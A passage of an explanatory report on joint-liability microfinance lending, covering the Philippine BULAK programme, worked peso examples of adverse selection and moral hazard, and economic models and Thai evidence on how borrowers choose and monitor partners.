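# Joint-liability group lending and the evidence on peer monitoring

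## How a joint-liability loan works and what problem it addresses

Joint-liability lending is a way of lending to people who have nothing to pledge as security. Borrowers form a small group and take individual loans, but if one member fails to repay, the others either owe money or lose access to future loans. The method is used mainly in microfinance, which provides very small loans to poor households, and the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh made it famous. Economists became interested because lenders who used it reported high repayment from people whom ordinary banks turn away.

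The Green Bank of Caraga, a for-profit rural bank in the Philippines, ran a typical programme called BULAK. *Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) describes the programme's rules before August 2004, when the bank began to experiment with them. A lending centre usually started with 15 to 30 women from one village, all with small businesses. Most sold goods on a small scale or did work such as tailoring, food processing and farming, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Group versus Individual Liability for Microfinance Borrowers in the Philippines*. The women divided into groups of five within the centre.

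A first loan was between 1,000 and 5,000 pesos, roughly $18 to $90. The borrower repaid it over 8 to 25 weeks, in weekly instalments at the centre's meeting, with interest of 2.5% a month on the original amount. On a 5,000-peso loan over 25 weeks, the interest came to about 720 pesos and each instalment to about 229 pesos. She also put 10% of the instalment into her own savings account and 20 pesos into accounts belonging to the group and the centre, so she had to bring about 272 pesos every week.

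If she did not pay in full, the other four members of her group were liable first. The rest of the centre became liable only if the five could not cover the arrears. Giné and Karlan (2009) explain in *Group Versus Individual Liability*, an earlier version of the same study, that each woman also signed as "co-maker" of her groupmates' loans. They add that credit officers used their discretion in enforcing these rules, and that the bank went on lending to women in good standing while others were in default. The clause was therefore less strict in practice than on paper. This seems to be common, as many lenders whose contracts contain such a clause do not enforce it.

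### Why lenders avoid borrowers without collateral

A bank that lends against a house can sell the house if the borrower does not pay, which gives the borrower a reason to be careful with the money. Poor households rarely have anything similar to offer. In the speech *Micro matters, macro momentum*, Reserve Bank of India deputy governor Swaminathan (2025) says they have irregular incomes, thin documentation and no collateral. *Geographic and Institutional Expansion of Microfinance in India*, by the Indian industry association Sa-Dhan, also cites small loan sizes and complex procedures as obstacles. The work of assessing a borrower does not shrink in proportion to the loan, so a bank can easily spend more on checking a $90 loan than it will earn in interest.

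Economists say such a borrower has limited liability, meaning that if her project fails, she pays nothing because the lender has nothing to seize. In Ghatak (2000), *Screening by the Company You Keep*, a borrower is liable up to the wealth she can pledge, which the basic model sets at zero, and the lender cannot imprison her or impose other punishments outside the contract. The lender then bears the loss when a project fails but gets no share of an unusually good result.

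Suppose a lender must get back an average of 1,080 pesos for every 1,000 it lends. If a project succeeds with probability p and a successful borrower repays r pesos per peso lent, the lender breaks even when p × r = 1.08. Safe borrowers have projects that succeed with p = 0.9 and then yield 1,667 pesos. Risky borrowers have projects that succeed with p = 0.6 and then yield 2,500 pesos. Both kinds of project are worth 1,500 pesos on average. A lender who could tell the borrowers apart would charge the safe ones r = 1.2 and the risky ones r = 1.8.

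**Adverse selection** arises when the lender cannot tell safe borrowers from risky ones. If half the borrowers are of each type, the average p is 0.75 and the lender must charge everyone r = 1.44. A safe borrower then pays 1,296 pesos on average and a risky one only 864, because the risky one more often pays nothing. The safe borrower keeps 204 pesos from her project, so if she could earn 250 at other work, she will not borrow. Only risky borrowers remain, and r rises to 1.8. This is a loss because her project would have covered both the lender's 1,080 pesos and her own 250, with 170 left over. Ghatak takes this case from Stiglitz and Weiss (1981). Where risky projects are worth less on average than safe ones, the opposite can happen, and safe borrowers' payments can keep unproductive projects going.

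**Moral hazard before the outcome** concerns what a borrower does once she has the money. Suppose an individual borrower can choose between the two projects, and the lender charges r = 1.2 because it expects her to choose the safe one. The safe project leaves her 420 pesos on average, while the risky one leaves her 780 because she repays in only six cases out of ten. Even if the risky project were worth 1,200 pesos on average instead of 1,500, she would still prefer it, since it would leave her 480. When she chooses the risky project, the lender receives an average of 720 pesos instead of the 1,080 it expected.

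**Strategic default** is non-payment by a borrower who could pay. Her project has succeeded, she has 1,667 pesos, and she owes 1,200. If the lender cannot see her takings, she can report a failure. Even if it can see them, it may have no practical way to make her pay. The lender also has to distinguish her from a neighbour whose business really did fail, and an investigation would cost too much for a loan this size. The lender's remaining option is to threaten to refuse her the next loan, which works only as long as she values that loan more than the money she would keep.

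Theorists usually study these problems separately. In Ghatak's model, the lender can observe success or failure at no cost and enforcement is cheap, so strategic default cannot happen. *Group lending without joint liability* (De Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak, 2016) instead assumes that the lender cannot observe a borrower's output and can only refuse further loans. A result derived under one set of assumptions does not automatically hold under the other, which matters when experimenters test "the theory" of joint liability.

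### What the liability clause changes

Under individual liability, a successful borrower owes only r per unit lent. Under joint liability, she also owes q per unit lent if her partner fails. For example, two safe borrowers each have a loan of 1,000 pesos and a probability of success p = 0.9, and their projects succeed or fail independently. The lender lowers r from 1.20 to 1.15 and sets q at 0.5. A successful borrower now pays 1,150 pesos if her partner also succeeds and 1,650 if her partner fails.

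| Outcome for the pair | Probability | Lender receives under individual liability (r = 1.20) | Lender receives under joint liability (r = 1.15, q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.81 | 2,400 | 2,300 |
| One succeeds, one fails | 0.18 | 1,200 | 1,650 |
| Both fail | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 2,160 | 2,160 |

In symbols, each borrower's expected payment per unit lent is p × r + p × (1 − p) × q, which here is 1.035 + 0.045 = 1.08. The lender is exactly as well off as before, and so are the borrowers on average. The joint-liability clause moves part of the charge from cases where both borrowers succeed to cases where only one does. Any gain has to come from a change in who joins, what they do with the money, or whether they pay.

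In the example, a successful safe borrower has 1,667 pesos, just enough to pay 1,650. If her project returned slightly less, the lender could not collect the guarantee in full, because limited liability protects her as a guarantor as well as a borrower.

Few lenders write q into the contract as a fixed sum. More often they refuse new loans to the whole group until somebody clears the debt, and members lend to one another to clear it. Ghatak interprets q in that case as the cost of giving up present consumption for a partner's sake. A woman who cannot borrow elsewhere bears this cost even if her partner later repays her, because she has no easy way to replace the money in the meantime. Joint liability also differs from an ordinary loan with a co-signer, where the bank wants someone it knows or someone who owns something. The guarantors in a joint-liability group are all borrowers themselves,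 and they may own nothing and be unknown to the bank.

### Features that come bundled with joint liability

Giné and Karlan distinguish joint liability from group lending, which much writing about microfinance blurs together. Joint liability is a term of the contract, while group lending is any lending organised through groups and can work well with individual liability. BULAK combined the liability clause with several other features, each of which could raise repayment by itself.

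- **Meetings.** A credit officer who meets 20 borrowers in one place saves time that the bank would otherwise spend on visits. The borrowers supply the time instead.
- **Public payment.** A woman who does not pay does so in front of her neighbours. She may need an informal loan from them one day, so her reputation is at stake whether or not they are liable for her.
- **Forced savings.** Besides the weekly amounts, each BULAK borrower deposited 100 pesos plus 2% of the loan when she received it. Her savings could go towards her debts, which made them a modest form of collateral. The group's shared savings stood behind any member's arrears, and to that extent they were joint liability in cash.
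- **Growing loans.** The size of the next loan depended on repayment of the last one, and also on attendance, savings and the growth of the business. A borrower with bigger loans ahead of her has more to lose by defaulting.
- **Refusal of future credit.** A lender that cuts off only the defaulter is using individual liability. It becomes joint liability when the lender also cuts off her partners.

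A high repayment rate in a programme with all these features is weak evidence that any one of them improves repayment. When Green Bank removed the liability clause from randomly chosen centres and kept the weekly meetings, default did not rise. Comparisons between lenders are just as hard to interpret, because each lender chooses a contract to suit the place where it works, and borrowers choose between lenders.

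### From Grameen to the present

Joint-liability lending is older than microfinance. Credit cooperatives in mid-nineteenth-century Germany used it and had a remarkable repayment record, and other parts of Europe copied them. Grameen started very small in 1976 and had more than 2 million borrowers by 1996, most of them poor rural women. Borrowers from the same village formed their own groups, pledged no collateral and were liable for one another's loans. Ghatak cites an early estimate that put Grameen's default rate at about 2%, against 60 to 70% for comparable loans from conventional lenders. A later estimate by the economist Jonathan Morduch was 7.8%, still far below the conventional figure. Governments and charities in many countries used Grameen as a model.

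Some of the best-known lenders later moved away from joint liability, partly because clients disliked the tension it caused. Grameen's revised programme, Grameen II, let defaulters renegotiate their loans without calling on the group. ASA, another large Bangladeshi lender, expanded quickly with individual liability, and BancoSol in Bolivia converted a large share of its portfolio. Grameen and ASA kept the group meetings. But Grameen's American programme and India's self-help groups, which are savings groups that also borrow from banks, use joint liability.

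It is hard to establish how common joint liability is now, because most statistics record how lenders deliver a loan and not who is liable for it. The research company 60 Decibels surveys borrowers in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its *Microfinance Index 2025* (Baqueiro Fuentes, Sukumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38% of 24,185 clients had group loans and the rest had individual ones. Some of those group loans will carry individual liability. Of the 85 lenders in the survey, 22% offered only group loans, 36% offered only individual loans, and the remainder offered both. The share of clients with group loans was 44% a year earlier, but the mix of clients had changed and lenders take part voluntarily, so the drop is poor evidence of a trend.

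In India, "joint liability group" (JLG) is still the everyday name for a large part of the microfinance industry. Sa-Dhan (2025) defines it as 4 to 8 borrowers, each liable for the loan of every member. Its annual report lists 139.9 million microfinance loan accounts at the end of March 2025, worth 3.81 trillion rupees, and describes them as "the JLG model". The label probably covers some loans without joint liability. The credit-bureau data in *Microfinance Outlook September 2025* (TransUnion CIBIL and Sa-Dhan, 2025) include loans to individuals alongside loans to joint liability groups. According to *A quiet revolution is lifting the poor* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026), the Reserve Bank defines a microfinance loan as a collateral-free loan to a household with an income of up to 300,000 rupees a year, a definition that does not require borrowers to guarantee one another.

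The Indian sector has also shrunk. *Bank lending to small borrowers slows down* (Petkar, 2025) reports Reserve Bank figures showing that banks' new lending to joint liability groups fell by 58% in the financial year 2024–25. CRIF High Mark's *MicroLend* (2026) puts the whole microfinance portfolio at 3.31 trillion rupees in March 2026, 13.2% less than a year before. More than half of that fall came from lenders moving loans from their microfinance books to their retail books. Tens of millions of Indians probably still borrow on joint-liability terms, at least on paper, but these figures don't show how many have partners who would actually have to pay if they defaulted.

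### What partners do for the lender

Economists credit joint liability with three mechanisms, one for each of the problems that limited liability creates. Peer screening works against adverse selection because borrowers choose partners by what they know about one another's riskiness. In the example above, a safe borrower who swapped a safe partner for a risky one would pay 1,215 pesos on average instead of 1,080, so she has a reason to choose a safe partner. Peer monitoring works against moral hazard because partners watch what a borrower does with the money and how she is repaying. Peer enforcement, which covers pressure, help and sanctions, works against strategic default.

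This account assumes the borrowers are separate people who know each other well but have different projects and interests. Would screening, monitoring and enforcement still work if they were instead copies of one mind, alike when copied but possibly diverging afterwards, who vouched for one another? Each would know its partners better than any villager could. But none would have a safer partner to turn to, and whatever tempted one to gamble or withhold payment might tempt them all. They might also fail together, leaving no successful partner to pay q.

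## How borrowers choose their partners

Suppose a lender announces r and q and leaves the borrowers to form pairs. If a borrower succeeds with probability pᵢ and her partner with probability pⱼ, the borrower's expected payment per unit lent is

pᵢ × [r + q × (1 − pⱼ)]

She pays r on the same terms whoever her partner is, so only the part with q matters when she chooses. Take the safe and risky borrowers from the example above, with pₛ = 0.9 and pᵣ = 0.6, and set q at 0.4. On a loan of 1,000 pesos, the guarantee then costs these amounts on average:

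| Borrower | With a safe partner | With a risky partner | Value of having the safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 36 pesos | 144 pesos | 108 pesos |
| Risky | 24 pesos | 96 pesos | 72 pesos |

Every borrower would prefer a safe partner, but the value of one, pᵢ × q × (pₛ − pᵣ), rises with the borrower's own chance of success, pᵢ. A partner's failure costs her money only if she has succeeded herself, and a risky borrower more often fails and can pay nothing. To attract a safe partner, a risky borrower would have to make up the 108 pesos that the safe borrower would lose by giving up a safe partner of her own. The risky borrower cannot afford this because she would gain only 72 pesos.

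In *Group lending, local information and peer selection*, Ghatak (1999) looks for stable pairings, where no two women in different pairs could join up without leaving at least one of them worse off. If there is an even number of each type, the only stable arrangement is safe with safe and risky with risky, which economists call assortative matching. The proof resembles Gary Becker's model of marriage. It also works for many types of borrower and for larger groups, and it does not depend on whether safe and risky projects are worth the same on average.

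The proof assumes that women with no wealth can compensate each other for partnering. They could offer free labour or a promised share of the harvest, which a distant bank could not easily accept or check.

In the table, two sorted pairs pay a total of 264 pesos in guarantees, while two mixed pairs would pay 336, because q falls due only when exactly one partner succeeds, which happens more often in a mixed pair. At fixed terms, then, sorting saves the borrowers 72 pesos and the lender loses the same amount. Sorting helps the lender only indirectly, through the way it divides the guarantee payments between safe and risky borrowers.

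### A lower price for safe borrowers

Under the same contract, a woman who succeeds expects to pay r plus 0.04 if she is in a safe pair and r plus 0.16 if she is in a risky one. The effective price is therefore 0.12 lower for the safe borrower. A fully informed lender would charge safe borrowers 1.2 and risky borrowers 1.8, so the contract gives a fifth of that difference.

A discount of that size can be enough to bring safe borrowers back. Suppose half the borrowers are of each type, as before, but both types' projects return 1,600 pesos on average and a safe borrower could earn 330 pesos from other work. An individual loan at r = 1.44 would leave her 304 pesos on average, so she doesn't borrow. With q = 0.4, the lender breaks even across all borrowers at r = 1.352. The safe borrower then pays 1,253 pesos on average and keeps 347, so she borrows.

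The risky borrowers also gain, paying 907 pesos on average instead of the 1,080 they paid when they were the only customers. Ghatak gives conditions under which every type of borrower is better off like this. The result depends on safe borrowers not having borrowed at the start. If they were already borrowing on individual terms, the clause only moves some of the cost from them to the risky borrowers.

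The projects in this example had to be more profitable than the 1,500-peso ones used earlier. A safe borrower whose 1,500-peso project succeeds has only 1,667 pesos, but on these terms she would owe 1,752 if her partner failed. The lender would have to cut q to about 0.29, which would leave her with 235 pesos. She would still not borrow, because other work paid 250 in that example. Ghatak concludes that when successful projects yield too little to cover both payments, a lender may need a subsidy to make joint liability work, which may be one reason why group lending has a mixed record.

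In *Group lending, matching patterns, and the mystery of microcredit*, Ahlin (2020) emphasizes that a lender can give safe borrowers a discount without finding out who is safe. Even a passive lender with one standard contract does this, provided safe borrowers have safer partners.

### Contracts that reveal who is safe

A lender can also offer two contracts and infer a borrower's risk from the one she chooses. When a woman in a safe pair succeeds, she has to pay q only one time in ten, so she would accept up to 100 pesos more liability for her partner in exchange for 10 pesos off her own repayment. A woman in a risky pair has to pay q four times in ten when she succeeds, so she would accept only 25 pesos more. If one contract has a high q and a low r, and the other a low q and a high r, safe pairs take the first and risky pairs the second. Collateral can separate borrowers in the same way,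 because a safe borrower will seldom lose what she pledges.

In Ghatak's version of this menu, the lender breaks even on each type separately, as it would if it could tell them apart. The dividing point between the two contracts is where the lender breaks even on both types, at r = 1.0 and q = 2.0 with the numbers used here. A safe pair's contract must have a q of at least 2.0.

Five years later, Gangopadhyay, Ghatak and Lensink pointed out in *Joint Liability Lending and the Peer Selection Effect* that q is always larger than r at the dividing line, so a pair can pay less by hiding a failure. Suppose one woman succeeds and the other fails. On loans of 1,000 pesos, the pair owes 1,000 for the successful woman's loan and 2,000 for the guarantee, or 3,000 in total. If the successful woman gives 1,000 pesos to her partner, who hands it in as though her own project had succeeded, the pair pays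 only 2,000. The original paper ruled this out by assuming that the lender can see success and failure. But it justified that assumption by supposing that the lender investigates borrowers who do not pay, and the lender would not investigate this pair because both women pay.

Under the correction, q cannot exceed r. Lenders seem to respect this limit in practice, as they rarely ask a guarantor for more than her partner owed. In the corrected menu, risky borrowers take an individual loan at r = 1.8. Safe pairs take a joint-liability loan with q equal to r, at a price just high enough that risky pairs gain nothing by choosing it. In this example, that price is 1.286.

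A safe borrower then pays 1,273 pesos on average for a loan that costs the lender 1,080, only slightly less than the 1,296 she would pay on an individual loan that everyone took. Competition cannot lower her payment to the lender's cost, because risky pairs would then want the same contract. At these success probabilities, more than about 45% of all borrowers must be risky for the menu to bring back safe borrowers whom individual lending has lost. Gangopadhyay and colleagues show that safe borrowers can do better if the lender charges them less but turns some applicants away, since risky borrowers then prefer a loan they are sure to get.

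A single contract may be better than a menu. If the lender offered everyone the same contract, with both r and q set at 1.18, it would break even. Safe borrowers would pay 1,169 pesos and risky ones 991, both less than under the corrected menu. This fits a result Ahlin cites from his earlier work, that one joint-liability contract can be as efficient as any menu. The case for joint liability as a remedy for adverse selection therefore does not depend on lenders offering several contracts, which few do.

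### What borrowers need to know and be free to do

Guttman (2007), in *Repayment Performance in Microcredit Programs*, lists three conditions for the sorting result: groups form themselves, members can make side payments, and borrowers know one another's type.

Lenders usually let borrowers choose their partners, though some, such as FINCA in Peru, have assigned people to groups. In a small village, a borrower may not find anyone whose risk exactly matches her own. Ahlin shows that borrowers still sort themselves by risk, though less precisely, with the safest few joining together, then the next safest, and so on down to the riskiest.

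Borrowers sort by risk more easily when they cannot pay each other to become partners. Everyone wants a safe partner, so safe borrowers choose each other and risky borrowers are left to pair among themselves. Ghatak included these side payments in his model to show that they could not undo this sorting.

Borrowers' knowledge of one another's risk matters more. If women choose partners for reasons unrelated to risk, a safe woman is as likely as a risky one to end up with a risky partner. In the example, every successful borrower would then expect to pay 0.10 for her guarantee, and the discount would disappear. But if women pair up with friends or neighbours, and friends tend to run similar risks, groups will still be partly sorted by risk and some of the discount will survive, even if no one judges risk deliberately. The report later discusses experiments on how much villagers know about one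 another.

Joint liability can help even when borrowers know nothing about their potential partners. In *Peer Group Formation in an Adverse Selection Model*, Armendariz de Aghion and Gollier (2000) study this case with a bank that can discover a borrower's takings only through a costly audit. They find that groups can still lower interest rates and end credit rationing, in which lenders refuse loans to people who would pay the going rate. Ahlin explains that this happens because a risky project that succeeds yields more than a safe one, so the bank can take more when an audit finds a successful risky borrower.

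The 1,500-peso projects illustrate this. Suppose partners meet at random and each pair owes 2,507 pesos on two loans of 1,000. If one partner's project fails, the bank audits the other partner and takes what she has, up to the full debt, so a safe borrower hands over all of her 1,667 pesos and a risky one all of her 2,500. The bank breaks even, leaving aside the cost of the audits. Safe borrowers pay 1,221 pesos on average instead of 1,296, and risky ones pay 939 instead of 864. A safe borrower would then keep 279 pesos on average, so she would now choose the loan over the other work, which pays 250.

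Joint liability with a random partner works differently from peer screening because the borrowers contribute no information. Gangopadhyay and colleagues, who credit the idea to the economist David de Meza, liken it to an interest rate set by lottery. Even on very small loans, the bank must be able to find and seize a borrower's earnings. Ghatak assumes it cannot do this. A successful borrower also loses everything whenever her partner fails.

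### When risky borrowers can outbid safe ones

In Ghatak's model, each borrower takes one loan and owes nothing more if her project fails. Many lenders, however, threaten to deny the whole group future loans. Guttman (2008), in *Assortative matching, adverse selection, and group lending*, shows that under this threat safe borrowers can join risky ones rather than each other.

A simplified version shows how. Suppose each woman values her future loans at V per unit lent, and the lender refuses both women if both of them fail. If only one fails, the other pays q and both can borrow again. A safe partner is now useful in two situations. When a woman succeeds, a safe partner is less likely to cost her q. When she fails, a safe partner is more likely to save her access to credit. The value of having a safe partner instead of a risky one becomes

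(pₛ − pᵣ) × [pᵢ × q + (1 − pᵢ) × V]

The q term is still larger for safe borrowers, but the V term is larger for risky borrowers, who fail more often and so need rescuing more often. If q is 0.4 and V is 0.6, a safe partner on a 1,000-peso loan is worth 126 pesos to a safe woman and 144 to a risky one. The risky woman can now outbid the safe woman for a safe partner, so mixed pairs form.

In this version, sorting reverses when V is larger than q, which may be common. If the only sanction is the loss of future loans, a successful woman will cover her partner's debt only if those loans are worth at least q to her. So risky borrowers bid for safe partners under nearly the same condition that makes partners willing to cover for each other. Guttman (2007) describes the threat to future loans as perhaps the most powerful incentive behind joint liability, and says that the sorting result holds only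 for a limited range of parameter values.

Safe women still prefer safe partners and will join risky ones only if somebody compensates them. *Assortative Matching, Adverse Selection, and Group Lending* therefore concludes, contrary to the earlier models, that sorting by risk is more certain when side payments are impossible. In a village where women can easily trade favours, safe women could well end up in groups with risky ones. Among strangers who cannot enforce promises of compensation, safe borrowers would choose each other if they could recognise each other.

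Ahlin objects that nobody has shown that the contracts behind the reversal are efficient. This is a fair objection about how lenders should design contracts, but it is not evidence of which contracts they use. Mixed pairs are also not necessarily bad for repayment. With the probabilities used here, both partners fail in 4% of mixed pairs, against an average of 8.5% across safe pairs and risky pairs. But with mixed pairs, the lender loses the built-in discount for safe borrowers. A safe woman with a risky partner faces the larger guarantee, and whether borrowing is worthwhile for her depends on what her partner gives her in return.

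### Do real groups sort by risk?

For a long time the evidence was indirect. Muhammad Yunus, the founder of Grameen, said in 1994 that prospective members often "screen each other out" before settling on a group of five. Signe-Mary McKernan's study of 87 Bangladeshi villages, which Ghatak cites, found that hard-to-observe traits that raise a household's profits also make it more likely to join a programme. This suggests that programmes attract or admit better borrowers, but it does not show that safe and risky members end up in different groups.

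To test that, a researcher needs to know how risky individual members are in several groups from the same village. Ahlin found such data on clients of Thailand's Bank for Agriculture and Agricultural Cooperatives, a state bank that let farmers take smaller loans with only a group guarantee. Groups usually had 5 to 15 members, who proposed themselves to the bank. Only 12% of groups reported that the bank had rejected any of the proposed members.

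In April and May 2000, interviewers asked up to five members from each of 87 groups what income they expected the next year, and what it would be in a good year and in a bad one. If those two outcomes are the only ones possible, the answers determine each person's probability of success, p. For example, a farmer who expects 60,000 baht, with 40,000 in a bad year and 80,000 in a good one, has p = 0.5 because 60,000 is halfway between the two.

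For each village with more than one group, Ahlin then worked out every way of dividing the same people into groups of the same sizes, and ranked the divisions by how alike in risk the members of each group were. Eight people, for example, can form two groups of four in 35 ways. The actual division would always rank as the most alike if borrowers had sorted as Ghatak predicts, and would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking if they had chosen partners without regard to risk.

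In the average village, groups were more alike in success probability than 57% of the alternative groupings, and more alike in the variability of income relative to its average than 63% of them. Ahlin rejected random matching at the 5% level on both measures, but the groups were closer to random than to fully sorted. The results support the direction of Ghatak's prediction much more strongly than its size.

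The effect on prices was even smaller. Ahlin compares borrowers whose success probabilities differ by 0.25, one standard deviation in the sample. With perfect sorting and full liability for partners' debts, the safer borrower would get a discount of 27.5 percentage points on the effective interest rate. The estimates for the actual groups range from a surcharge of about 0.1 points to a discount of about 2.4 points.

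In terms of adverse selection, the Thai groups offer safe borrowers a modest discount at best, and Ahlin doubts it would transform a credit market. One reason the discount is modest is that villages are small. A safe borrower cannot be her own partner, so the people she can choose from are slightly riskier than those available to a risky neighbour. In a village of 150 households where 22% borrow, the safer borrower would pay about 0.8 points more than the riskier one if partners were matched at random. Some sorting is needed just to offset this difference.

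The data may understate the sorting. The average success probability in the survey was only 0.43, which is implausibly low, and errors in measuring risk make groups look more random than they are. But the contract may also have weakened the sorting itself. The Thai bank could pursue members for a partner's debt, and some members said that a partner's default had delayed their own next loan. Liability for a partner's debt favours assortative matching, but delaying loans may work against it, so a weak pattern is roughly what one might expect if both rules applied.

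Ahlin cannot tell why members resemble each other. They may have judged each other's risk, or they may be relatives who farm in similar ways. The reason does not affect the discount, because a safe borrower with safe partners pays less however she came to have them. But it matters a great deal for studies of repayment. *Exploiting Social Networks to Alleviate Credit Market Failures* (2002) discusses research in which close-knit groups repay better than others. Since borrowers choose their groups, the close-knit ones may contain people who would have repaid anyway.

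The interviews also took place after the groups had formed, so members who differed at the start may have become more alike by copying one another's projects or pressing a reckless partner to be more careful.

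## How liability for a partner changes risk-taking and monitoring

In Ghatak's model, a borrower is safe or risky by nature. In practice, she can also decide how much risk to take once she has the money. Partners who are liable for her loan have a reason to want her to be careful, but they may also be tempted to gamble themselves and leave the monitoring to others.

### A pair that chooses together

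Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, attributed most of Grameen's success to peer monitoring and asked whether it was worth the extra risk that borrowers take on. In an example that illustrates the argument, two women each borrow 1,000 pesos, and each can choose a safe or a risky project. The safe project has a 0.9 probability of success and yields 2,000 pesos if it succeeds, for an average of 1,800. The risky project has a 0.5 probability of success and yields 2,680 pesos if it succeeds, for an average of 1,340. A failed project yields nothing, and the lender must recover an average of 1,100 pesos per loan.

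Under individual liability, a borrower keeps 0.9 × (2.00 − r) per unit lent from the safe project and 0.5 × (2.68 − r) from the risky one, so she prefers the safe project only if r is below 1.15. But the lender needs r = 1.1 / 0.9 = 1.222 to break even on safe projects. At that rate, the safe project leaves her 700 pesos on average and the risky one 729, so she chooses the risky one, and the lender gets back 611 pesos on average instead of 1,100. A lender who foresees this has to charge r = 2.2, which leaves her only 240 pesos. She would be 460 pesos better off if she could commit to the safe project, but the lender cannot enforce that promise.

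Now suppose each woman owes another 400 pesos if she succeeds and her partner fails, so q = 0.4. If both play safe, the lender breaks even at r = 1.182. What a woman keeps now depends on both choices:

| Her project | Her partner's project | What she keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 700 pesos |
| Risky | Risky | 649 pesos |
| Risky | Safe | 729 pesos |
| Safe | Risky | 556 pesos |

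If the women decide together and both do the same thing, they play safe, because 700 pesos is more than 649. Exactly one partner succeeds in 18% of safe pairs but in half of gambling pairs, so the guarantee costs a safe woman 36 pesos on average and a gambling woman 100. The lower r gives the safe woman back all 36 pesos but the gambling woman only 20. Any q above about 0.145 would make the pair play safe. These figures assume that the two projects succeed independently, and the guarantee has less effect if partners tend to fail together.

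In Stiglitz's model, larger loans make borrowers more tempted to choose a risky project over a safe one, because the risky project has higher fixed costs and benefits more from a larger scale. A bank that lends to individuals limits this risk by keeping loans small, even though borrowers would like to borrow more at the going interest rate. When neighbours guarantee each other's loans, the bank can lend more before they switch to the risky project.

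Joint liability makes borrowers carry risk that the bank could bear more easily. In the example, a successful woman owes either 1,182 or 1,582 pesos, depending on her partner's luck, instead of a certain 1,222. Stiglitz proves that some liability is still worthwhile for borrowers who dislike risk. When q is close to zero, a woman's income hardly depends on her partner, so the first few pesos of liability add almost nothing to the burden of risk but already make gambling less attractive. The proof covers only low levels of q, so it does not show that borrowers gain when they have to cover a partner's whole debt, as many lenders require.

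Stiglitz also assumes that neighbours see each other's projects at no cost and choose jointly. A woman could report her partner to the bank for gambling, but the partner would have time to report her in return, so neither has a reason to break an agreement. He adds that social sanctions would enforce their agreements, and that a woman can force a partner who gambles to reverse the decision.

### When each partner chooses for herself

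Ahlin and Townsend (2006), in *Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending*, drop the assumption that partners choose together. In the example, if a woman's partner plays safe, she keeps 700 pesos by playing safe and 729 by gambling. If her partner gambles, she keeps 556 pesos by playing safe and 649 by gambling. She does better by gambling in either case, and so does her partner, so both gamble and keep 649 pesos each, although each would keep 700 if both played safe.

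A woman who gambles while her partner plays safe gives up 460 pesos of expected output, but her expected payments fall by 489 pesos, from 1,100 to 611. Much of the harm falls on her partner, who loses an average of 144 pesos from having to cover for her more often.

A higher q would not solve this problem. A successful woman with a safe partner expects to pay r + 0.1 × q per unit lent. The lender breaks even on a safe pair when that sum is 1.222, so a higher q only lowers r by a matching amount. The borrower plays safe only if the sum is below 1.15, the same threshold as under individual liability. The clause makes her pay when her partner fails, so by itself it gives her no new reason to play safe.

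She would decide differently if gambling brought a penalty that cost her more than 29 pesos. Her partner has a motive to impose one because the partner stands to lose 144 pesos, but the partner must first find out about the gamble and have some way to punish or prevent it. Monitoring and punishment therefore give the borrower a reason to be careful that the joint-liability clause alone does not.

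Che's *Joint Liability and Peer Monitoring under Group Lending* finds that in a single round of lending, partners' temptation to free-ride can make group loans less attractive than individual ones. If the projects repeat indefinitely, joint liability gives members a credible way to punish each other. In the example, a woman could respond to a partner's gamble by gambling in every later round. The partner would gain 29 pesos once and then lose 51 pesos in each round that followed. The partner would play safe if she valued the next round's money at more than about 36% of the same amount today. But this works only if the woman can tell a gamble from bad luck, since safe projects also fail.

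### Paying to watch a partner

In *Thy Neighbor's Keeper* (1994), Banerjee, Besley and Guinnane assume that monitoring takes effort and ask how much a liable partner will do. Ahlin and Townsend set out a simplified version in which one member borrows and another cosigns the loan. The borrower chooses her project's probability of success, p. Safer projects are worth more on average, but she keeps less from them because she repays more often, so she picks the riskiest project if no one monitors her.

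For example, suppose a borrower can choose any probability of success, p, from 0.5 to 0.9, and her average output rises steadily with p from 1,340 to 1,800 pesos. She owes 1,250 pesos if she succeeds. Each increase of 0.1 in p adds 115 pesos to her average output but 125 to her average repayment, so it costs her 10 pesos. To keep her at p = 0.7 rather than 0.5, the cosigner must be able to threaten a penalty of 20 pesos. Keeping her at p = 0.9 requires a penalty of 40.

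The ability to threaten these penalties also costs the cosigner something. She has to spend time checking on the borrower and may damage the friendship. Banerjee and his co-authors assume that each extra peso of penalty costs her more than the last. In the example, a threat of c pesos costs her c²/10, so she pays 40 pesos for a threat of 20 pesos and 160 for a threat of 40. If the borrower fails, the cosigner owes q. She chooses how closely to monitor by weighing this cost against the chance of having to pay:

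q = M′(c) × [r − E′(p)]

The left side is what she saves, per unit of p, by making the project slightly safer. On the right, M′(c) is the cost of threatening one more peso of penalty, and r − E′(p) is the extra penalty needed per unit of p, because it measures how much the borrower loses by being more careful. In the example, r − E′(p) is 100 pesos and M′(c) is c/5, which gives these results:

| What the cosigner owes if the loan fails | Borrower's p | Penalty threatened | Cost of monitoring to the cosigner | Lender receives on average |
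|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pesos | 0.5 | 0 pesos | 0 pesos | 625 pesos |
| 400 pesos | 0.7 | 20 pesos | 40 pesos | 995 pesos |
| 800 pesos | 0.9 | 40 pesos | 160 pesos | 1,205 pesos |

More liability therefore leads to more monitoring and safer projects. But at the highest level of liability, the cosigner loses 240 pesos on average, 160 on monitoring and 80 on the guarantee, so she will want something in return for signing. She must also have the 800 pesos available when the loan fails, while a guarantor in Stiglitz's model pays only if her own project has succeeded.

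Because of that difference, the two models make opposite predictions about the effect of q at a fixed interest rate. In Stiglitz's model only a successful borrower pays q, so it is partly a tax on success. Ahlin and Townsend show that a higher q can then push pairs towards risky projects, provided safe pairs pay it at least as often as risky ones. That condition is hard to meet. If safe projects succeed nine times in ten, it holds only when risky ones fail at least nine times in ten. The pair in the example above does not meet it.

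Ahlin and Townsend tested the predictions on borrowing groups in Thailand. They used the share of members without land as a measure of q, and found that groups with more landless members repaid less well, other things equal. This is weak evidence against the cosigner model, because landless members may also be poorer or have less reliable incomes, and either could lower repayment without any change in monitoring.

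### Free-riding and collusion

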